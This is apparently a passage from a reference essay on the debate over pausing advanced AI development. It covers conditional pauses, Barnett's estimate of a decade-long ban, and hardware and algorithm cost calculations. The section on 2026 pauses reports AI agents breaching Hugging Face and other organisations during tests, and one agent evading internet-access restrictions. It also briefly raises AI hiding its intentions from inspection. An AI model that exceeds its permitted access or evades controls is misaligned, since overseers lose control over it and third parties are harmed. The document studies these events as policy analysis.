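Manheim wrote that even a national law would take a year or more to come into effect, and that narrow treaties on nuclear weapons had needed years before talks could start and another three or four years to conclude. If the warning period lasts between six months and two and a half years, governments can't wait for the warning before they start negotiating. He had proposed a pause starting two years later and was content to make it conditional, though he expected models to set off the remaining alarms sooner than that.

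The case for a conditional pause still holds despite Manheim's objection, but the pause loses much of its appeal as a way to postpone the argument. Governments would have to agree on the tests and how to enforce the pause while the danger was still hypothetical, the same difficulty that campaigners for an immediate pause already faced.

### How much more a later month is worth

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, why he had not signed FLI's letter. He expected progress to accelerate greatly once AI could automate AI research, and thought that having two years rather than two months to make systems safe could then make an enormous difference. He also expected more political support by then, because the evidence would be clear.

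To put numbers on his argument, suppose that AI makes research ten times faster. A six-month pause at that stage would hold back five years' worth of progress at the old speed, while a six-month pause in 2023 would have held back six months' worth at most (this reference's calculation).

Shulman feared that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would use up the opportunity for a later one. Like Alexander, he expected it to favour companies and countries that did not take part. He noted that the letter restricted training runs but not chip factories or data centres, so countries that ignored it could keep building both. He thought a close race was the worst outcome, because a leader with little margin would not have six or twelve months to spend on safety. He might have thought differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

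He also considered a pause a poor use of political capital, because it would infuriate people who were not worried about AI and do little for those who were. He preferred alignment research and government supervision of the labs, which had fewer opponents and, he thought, larger benefits.

Holden Karnofsky would have favored an immediate pause if everyone had shared his views, but only under a worldwide regulation that also covered new chips and better training methods. He was unsure about what he called partial pauses, which exclude some countries or some of the work. He thought it would probably be good if the US Congress, with broad public support, banned training runs larger than the current ones, even without foreign participation or limits on hardware. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both opinions with low confidence.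 He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

His two examples restrict the labs in much the same way, but they differ in how long the restriction is likely to last and what other governments infer from it. These two factors also determine whether an early pause makes a later one more likely.

In a later Forum discussion, Davidson thought an international pause would be much more useful, "plausibly by 10x", once AI could help solve the problems the pause was meant to address. He preferred starting it in two years to starting immediately, and thought a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved roughly nothing useful. He called his views very tentative and did not derive the factor of ten.

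One reader asked why there could be only one pause, since an early pause might establish the institutions and precedent for another, and researchers could use it to make the next generation of AI more helpful. The reader also doubted that AI would help much with philosophy or long-term strategy if labs carried on as they were, because training methods at the time worked best where answers were quick and easy to check. Davidson agreed that a pause might make the next one more likely, but thought it could have the opposite effect if people saw nothing concrete come of it.

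Holly Elmore thought the idea of a single chance was wrong. In another thread, she argued that a pause would become more popular as people became familiar with it, and that campaigners have to start asking long before they expect to succeed. But they can campaign now for a pause that starts later, as one of her critics suggested.

### When a factor of ten decides the matter

Suppose that a pause now is worth 1 and a later one 10, and that there is a 40 per cent chance of getting the later one if nobody pauses now. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 10, or 4. (The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculations are this reference's own.)

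If pausing now exhausts people's patience and halves the chance of a later pause to 20 per cent, the total is 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 3, and waiting is better because it is worth 4. If the chance falls only to 35 per cent, the total is 4.5 and pausing now is better. If the early pause sets a precedent and the chance rises to 50 per cent, the total is 6. With a factor of ten, then, an early pause is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a later one by more than ten percentage points, to below 30 per cent. With a factor of two, it would be worthwhile even if it ruled out a later pause, because waiting would be worth only 0.8.

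Someone can therefore accept Davidson's factor and still want to pause now, if they think an early pause does little harm to the prospects of a later one. Nobody in the debate estimated that effect.

The result changes if the early pause uses up a limited lead. Suppose the leaders are a year ahead, each month of pause is worth 1 now and 10 later, and the chance of getting a later pause is again 40 per cent. Saving the whole lead is worth 0.4 × 12 × 10, or 48. Using six months of it now is worth 6 and leaves only six months for later. The early pause would be better only if it raised the chance of a later one from 40 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

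That is a lot to expect from a precedent, and it supports Shulman's view that leading labs should not pause early and alone. But if rivals also pause, nobody's lead shrinks, and the break-even returns to a loss of ten points. The case for an early pause is therefore much stronger for an international agreement than for the voluntary halt by a few companies that the letter first asked for.

The benefit of waiting also depends on whether research on weaker models helps with stronger ones. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commenter later said they did not know whether two to five years of experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could have produced methods that would have prevented the attack. If not, an earlier pause would have done little to prevent it.

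### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training, which no lab had done in 2023. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

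Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A broader pause followed at OpenAI in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date, but would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

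| Developer | What stopped | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and external cyber tests | Several weeks | Breaches of three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Open-ended | An agent's evasion of internet controls, or the probing of government sites |

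These pauses show that a leading lab will interrupt valuable training without a law or a treaty, even in a close race. They are weaker evidence for conditional pauses as the anonymous researcher described them. The labs reacted to harm or to a failure of their controls, whereas a conditional pause is supposed to start when a test reveals a dangerous ability, before anything goes wrong. The labs also decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume.

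OpenAI came closer to a capability trigger with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, but two days later it still began releasing the model, with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted.

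The August pauses were also too short to test whether a lab would give up much of its lead. If the gap to China was two to three months, a two-week pause used up between a sixth and a quarter of it, assuming the pause delayed OpenAI by the full two weeks (this reference's calculation). Semafor had already reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

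Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for far more time, "an extra year or two". Asia Society estimates that American labs lead China by two to three months. Amodei's figure is four to twelve times that, so the lead alone could not cover it. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore calls for coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments.

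## Barnett's estimate of the chance of a ban lasting over ten years

Governments can sustain a pause for longer than a lab could before losing its lead, but they may also continue it after its supporters want it to end. In the Forum debate, Matthew Barnett put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade, with no end date in sight, at 10 to 50 per cent. He also argued that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

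### What the 10 to 50 per cent refers to

Barnett estimated the chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. To count, the restrictions had to have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they did not have to be permanent. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking.

The ten years refer to how long restrictions delay the spread of advanced AI, not how long a law is in force. If advanced AI would otherwise have spread in 2035, the restrictions must delay it until after 2045, regardless of when they began. Nobody can observe when it would have spread without restrictions, so people could still disagree in the 2040s about whether the forecast had come true.

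The estimate covers every route to such a ban, and Barnett described three. Governments might pass an indefinite ban from the start, or extend a pause they had meant to be temporary. They might also regulate so strictly that building advanced AI stayed legal but became impossible in practice, much as American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Only the second route begins with a pause like the one proposed in FLI's letter. Barnett told a commenter that he was not claiming a short pause was very likely to become indefinite, and that he was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm.

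To use Barnett's estimate against the letter, a critic would need to know how much a six-month pause raises the chance of a long ban, and Barnett did not say. Even a small increase would matter, because each percentage point of probability of a ten-year delay adds 1.2 months of expected delay. The letter's pause would itself have delayed advanced AI by a month and a half at most. If it had also made a ten-year delay 1.25 percentage points more likely, that would have doubled the expected delay (this reference's calculation). Multiplying ten years by the full 10 to 50 per cent gives one to five years, but it is wrong to attribute all of that delay to the pause, because a ban might have happened without it.

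### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that stayed

Barnett sorted past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. The first group consisted of the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, the US Food and Drug Administration's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The second group consisted of the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which he connected to the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and the moratoria in many countries on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. Elsewhere in his post, he added Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The government meant it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

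Four of the seven moratoria became permanent, counting cloning and gene editing separately. If the seven were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would be 18 to 90 per cent (this reference's calculation). The cases show that some moratoria become permanent and others don't, but Barnett chose them for that purpose, so they can't be used to estimate how often moratoria become permanent.

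The share also applies only once a moratorium exists, whereas his forecast also depends on how likely one is. If half of all moratoria became permanent and there were no other route to a long ban, his 10 to 50 per cent would require a 20 to 100 per cent chance that governments impose a moratorium on AI. His other two routes make the range easier to defend, but the upper end is still high.

Appeals that nobody acted on are missing from the list. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited countries to consider prohibiting most geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, including attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. No country has adopted such a moratorium, according to SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*. FLI's letter is another example. Adding these two lowers the share from four in seven to four in nine, and there must be many more failed appeals.

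Two of the lasting bans are also weaker precedents than they look. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, before governments negotiated the treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Germany's three-month moratorium became permanent, but an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and much of the public and several parties had wanted that outcome for years.

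The closest match to the pause proposed in the letter is the halt to recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference, which FLI had cited as a precedent. The halt lasted seven months, according to Thorsteinson, an EA Forum user who nonetheless doubted that a voluntary moratorium would work for AI.

### Why governments might not lift a ban

Barnett's other arguments for expecting governments to extend a pause by default were better than the precedents. He doubted that any company could prove its system safe, since an AI might hide its intentions even from close inspection. People who feared for their jobs or preferred things as they were might take over the campaign and keep the ban going. Governments might also hesitate to lift the ban because they would foresee the jump in capabilities that an overhang causes, and the delay would make the eventual jump larger.

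The overhang argument is weak for a six-month pause, because the jump afterward would have been less than one doubling of effective compute. Overhang could help keep a ten-year ban in place, but it would be unlikely to extend a six-month pause to ten years. The other two reasons apply from the first day. A commenter expected pressure to end a ban, because AI capabilities would spread to the countries with the loosest rules and other governments would resume development to compete.

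Another commenter put the chance of a worldwide pause at zero. The commenter listed ten powers that could compete even under sanctions, including the United States, China, Israel and Taiwan, and gave each a 20 per cent chance of joining. Multiplying these chances together gives about one in ten million.

That calculation works only if each government decides independently. A reader objected that they would all be responding to the same facts about AI. If the first government has a 20 per cent chance of joining, and each of the others has a 90 per cent chance once those before it have joined, the chance of a worldwide pause is 7.7 per cent. If all ten always decide alike, it is 20 per cent (this reference's calculations). The commenter admitted that the decisions were not independent, but thought the reward for not pausing would grow as more countries paused. That could make the last few governments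 the hardest to persuade, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much harder.

### Human-level AI for a million dollars

Barnett's argument about enforcement begins with the cost of training. He used the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computing power to conclude that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023.

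He did not show how he got from the brain to a training run, but the step is easy to reconstruct. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 950 million seconds, close to 10⁹, and multiplying the two gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. On this reading, training an AI takes as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. Carlsmith also discussed estimates a hundred times lower and higher, which would put the training run between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

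The price is about right. Performing 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia H100 chips, running at 35 per cent of their top speed as assumed earlier, would take about 790,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.6 million (this reference's calculation).

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had already used 21 times as much compute as Barnett's figure to train GPT-4, which could not do nearly all human intellectual work. His figure therefore describes what would be possible with much better algorithms. A commenter objected that it assumes AI can learn as efficiently as people do, and Barnett replied that he had only said "eventually". He also considered whether evolution had given the brain a head start that developers would struggle to match, but he thought the human genome was too small for that. The part that differs between humans and chimpanzees is even smaller.

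"Eventually" could be a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with 2023 methods. Better algorithms would then have to cut the requirement by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. If the requirement halved every nine months, the rate Barnett cited, this would take 15 years. At half that speed, it would take 30 (this reference's calculation).

### How long a ban on hardware would hold

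Barnett next supposed that an international ban on computer hardware raised its cost by 1,000 per cent. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and he thought this progress might bring costs back to their old level in only a decade. A rise of 1,000 per cent makes the price 11 times as high, which takes about three and a half halvings to reverse. That would take 6.9 years at the faster rate and 10.4 years at the slower, so his estimate of a decade is near the slow end of the range.

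Even after hardware fell back to its old price, buyers would still be seven to ten years behind where they would have been without a ban, because computing would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime. That lag would last as long as the ban kept hardware 11 times as expensive as it would otherwise be. Barnett meant the example to show how little a hardware ban achieves, but the delay it implies from hardware alone is close to the ten years in his own forecast.

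Better algorithms shorten the delay considerably. The table gives this reference's calculations of how long the cost of training a given AI system would take to fall back to its level before the ban.

| Computing prices halve every | Compute required halves every | Time to return to the old cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | No improvement | 6.9 years |
| 3 years | No improvement | 10.4 years |
| 2.5 years | 9 months | 2.0 years |
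| 2.5 years | 3 years | 4.7 years |
| 5 years | 3 years | 6.5 years |
| 5 years | No improvement | 17.3 years |

If algorithms keep improving at the nine-month rate, an elevenfold price rise delays AI by only two years. The last two rows account for another objection from the comments, that such a large price rise would discourage chip makers from developing better hardware. In any row where the ban slows progress, the total delay is longer than the time shown, because AI keeps falling further behind where it would have been without a ban.

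### From cheap training to a police state

Barnett argued that a million-dollar training run is small enough to hide. He added that after one successful run, anyone could copy the resulting AI cheaply and perhaps use it on a consumer device, since the brain needs only 12 watts. He considered algorithmic progress harder to halt than hardware is to control, because it comes mostly from small experiments and from ideas that researchers share online. He thought governments would have to monitor the whole world and police what people normally regard as free speech.

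He also compared AI with tax havens. Governments have a strong interest in abolishing tax havens, but the havens persist because each one profits from its status. A country that broke a ban on AI might become richer within ten years than the rest of the world combined. He concluded that a global police state was plausibly the only way to make a ban last "more than a few decades", though he said he was uncertain of this. To show what such a state might involve, he quoted a scenario by Nick Bostrom in which everyone must wear a tag with cameras and microphones. He feared that such a regime would damage institutions and culture long after the ban ended.

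Barnett's figures suggest that it would take decades for training to become affordable at home. Once algorithms are as efficient as the brain, the cost of training depends only on the price of computing. At the historical rate, that cost would fall from $1 million to $1,000 in 20 to 30 years, or in 27 to 40 years if a ban had made hardware 11 times as expensive (this reference's calculation). A government would then have to monitor millions of homes instead of a few hundred data centres. If algorithms never become that efficient, or take a century to do so, the need to monitor homes would arise much later and the case for a police state would be weaker.

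Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 per cent covers any ban that delays AI by more than ten years, whereas a police state would become necessary only after several decades. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Barnett thought that ever-tighter regulation by existing institutions might hold back AI for 50 years, and that only something like a 1,000-year ban would need more drastic measures. His estimate is therefore not the probability of a police state, since most of the bans it covers could begin and end without one.

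Belrose relied on the same argument when she warned that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She referred readers to Barnett's post for the details, so the two warnings should not count as independent.

### Whether people would choose tyranny over AI

In a reply under Barnett's post, Zach Stein-Perlman accepted for the sake of argument that an indefinite pause needs totalitarian enforcement. He still considered global totalitarianism extremely unlikely and thought a pause would raise the risk only slightly, because people and states would almost certainly give up the pause if they had to choose between ending it and accepting totalitarianism. He also thought most of the benefit of pushing for a pause came from outcomes other than an indefinite one.

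Barnett answered that about 26 per cent of the world's population already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the twentieth century. This shows that tyranny is common in individual countries, but it is weak evidence about a world government, which has never existed and which today's autocracies would have reasons to resist. Stein-Perlman's reply is stronger for any pause that begins under democratic governments, because voters would notice the surveillance before it became complete.

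In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship. He thought global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that people who would happily vote to ban AI would stop supporting the ban when it applied to their laptops. But he was less sure that a long ban would need a police state. California has blocked most new housing, and he thought people a century ago would have considered that impossible without a police state.

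Barnett replied by email that the US Supreme Court had upheld zoning laws in 1926 and that many people at the time feared such an outcome. His better point was that an AI ban, unlike a housing ban, can't have exceptions, because banning AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland. Alexander conceded that bureaucracy might slow hardware and algorithms so much that training AI on a laptop never became possible. He thought this would be surprising, but more likely than a global police state.

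David Manheim mainly objected that Barnett was attacking a proposal nobody in the debate had made. Manheim wanted governments to build a "stop button" and then allow any kind of AI that experts had found safe, just as the test ban had not restricted laboratory research on nuclear power. Barnett pointed out that tens of thousands of people had signed a letter asking for a moratorium, and that the word normally means not building the technology until the moratorium ends.

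Manheim later wrote, in a passage that *Pause For Thought* quotes, that Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, longer than he had expected. He also found a naive fixed-length pause more plausible than before, and agreed with Barnett about how bad it might be. He still did not believe that governments would keep a policy indefinitely after everyone agreed it was irrelevant. His concession about the delay concerns what restrictions could achieve if governments imposed them, so it supports the ten-year figure but not Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 per cent.

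Manheim disagreed with Rob Bensinger, another participant, about the harm from a naive pause. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, had argued for a long pause on the grounds that people were "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than themselves. Anyone who shares that view would see a delay of more than ten years as the purpose of the policy.

### Muddling along

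Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts thought both sides were too dramatic. He pointed to nuclear power in the United States, where regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of society carried on. Someone told in 1978 that the country would not build another new nuclear plant until 2023 might, he suggested, have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

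The example is slightly oversimplified. Heninger noted that his dates run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and that a reactor begun in 1973 came into service in 2016. A commenter on Barnett's post, which uses the same example, blamed the high cost of nuclear plants more on poor project management than on regulation.

Heninger had other cases of restraint without tyranny, including geoengineering, biological weapons and the cloning of soldiers. He collected them while looking for technologies that people resisted, so, like Barnett's list, they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Some of the cases are also doubtful. Heninger acknowledged that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons after signing treaties against them. A reader pointed out that atomic gardening, which uses radiation to create new plant varieties, produced most of the grapefruit grown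 in Texas, so it hardly belonged on a list of abandoned technologies.

Barnett's strongest argument is that investors and researchers would move to other industries during a long ban, which he expected to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In the table above, this means moving from the row with a nine-month rate to the rows where algorithms improve slowly or not at all. Governments would not have to police algorithm research if few people were paid to do it. He also noted that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production. Politicians also can't be sure AI will bring the wealth its developers promise, he noted, which weakens the comparison with tax havens.

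Most of Heninger's evidence concerns restraint lasting about 50 years. He offered only a simple model of a 1,000-year ban, in which each generation must persuade the next that the institution is worth keeping. Under that model, a police state that nobody believes in would fail sooner than an ordinary regulator with public support.

If ordinary regulation can hold back a technology for half a century, as Heninger's reply suggests, the ten-year delay in Barnett's forecast is more likely and the expected harm from tyranny is lower. The main harm would then be the medicine and prosperity that people would go without, which Barnett also counted.

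### The forecasting tool that stopped at 2070

When Alexander restricted computing power as far as he could in his forecasting tool, the predicted date for transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070. This somewhat reassured him that a pause would be temporary.

A delay of 30 years is three times what Barnett's definition requires, so the result is compatible with his forecast. The delay is also similar to the 27 to 40 years that his figures imply before training becomes cheap enough for a hobbyist. Both calculations assume that algorithms and hardware keep improving under a ban, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. If Heninger is right that progress would slow dramatically, the delay could be longer than either calculation suggests. The tool also gives no probability that governments would impose such restrictions, which is the most uncertain part of Barnett's estimate.

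A commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses*, a later Forum post, thought that a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, but only if governments eventually lifted it. The commenter reasoned that advances in the rest of science would make advanced AI easier to build, so enforcement would have to become more restrictive. Barnett makes the same argument with numbers, but it holds whether the critical point comes after 20 years or 70.

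### The forecast three years later

It is too early to say whether Barnett was right, since even a ban that started in 2023 could not yet have delayed anything by ten years. He expected demands for regulation to become more common and more severe as AI improved, and they have. EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page lists two American bills from 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Introducing a bill is easy, however, so neither proposal is much evidence that a legislature will pass one, let alone that other countries will follow.

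Computing has meanwhile become cheaper. The $1 million run of September 2023 would cost about $300,000 three years later at the 49 per cent yearly improvement that Epoch AI found (this reference's calculation). In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI and may not know when they have passed the point of no return. He recommends that they take relatively cheap steps now so that they can restrain AI development later. Matthew Barnett worried instead that governments would be unable to stop restraining AI once they had begun.
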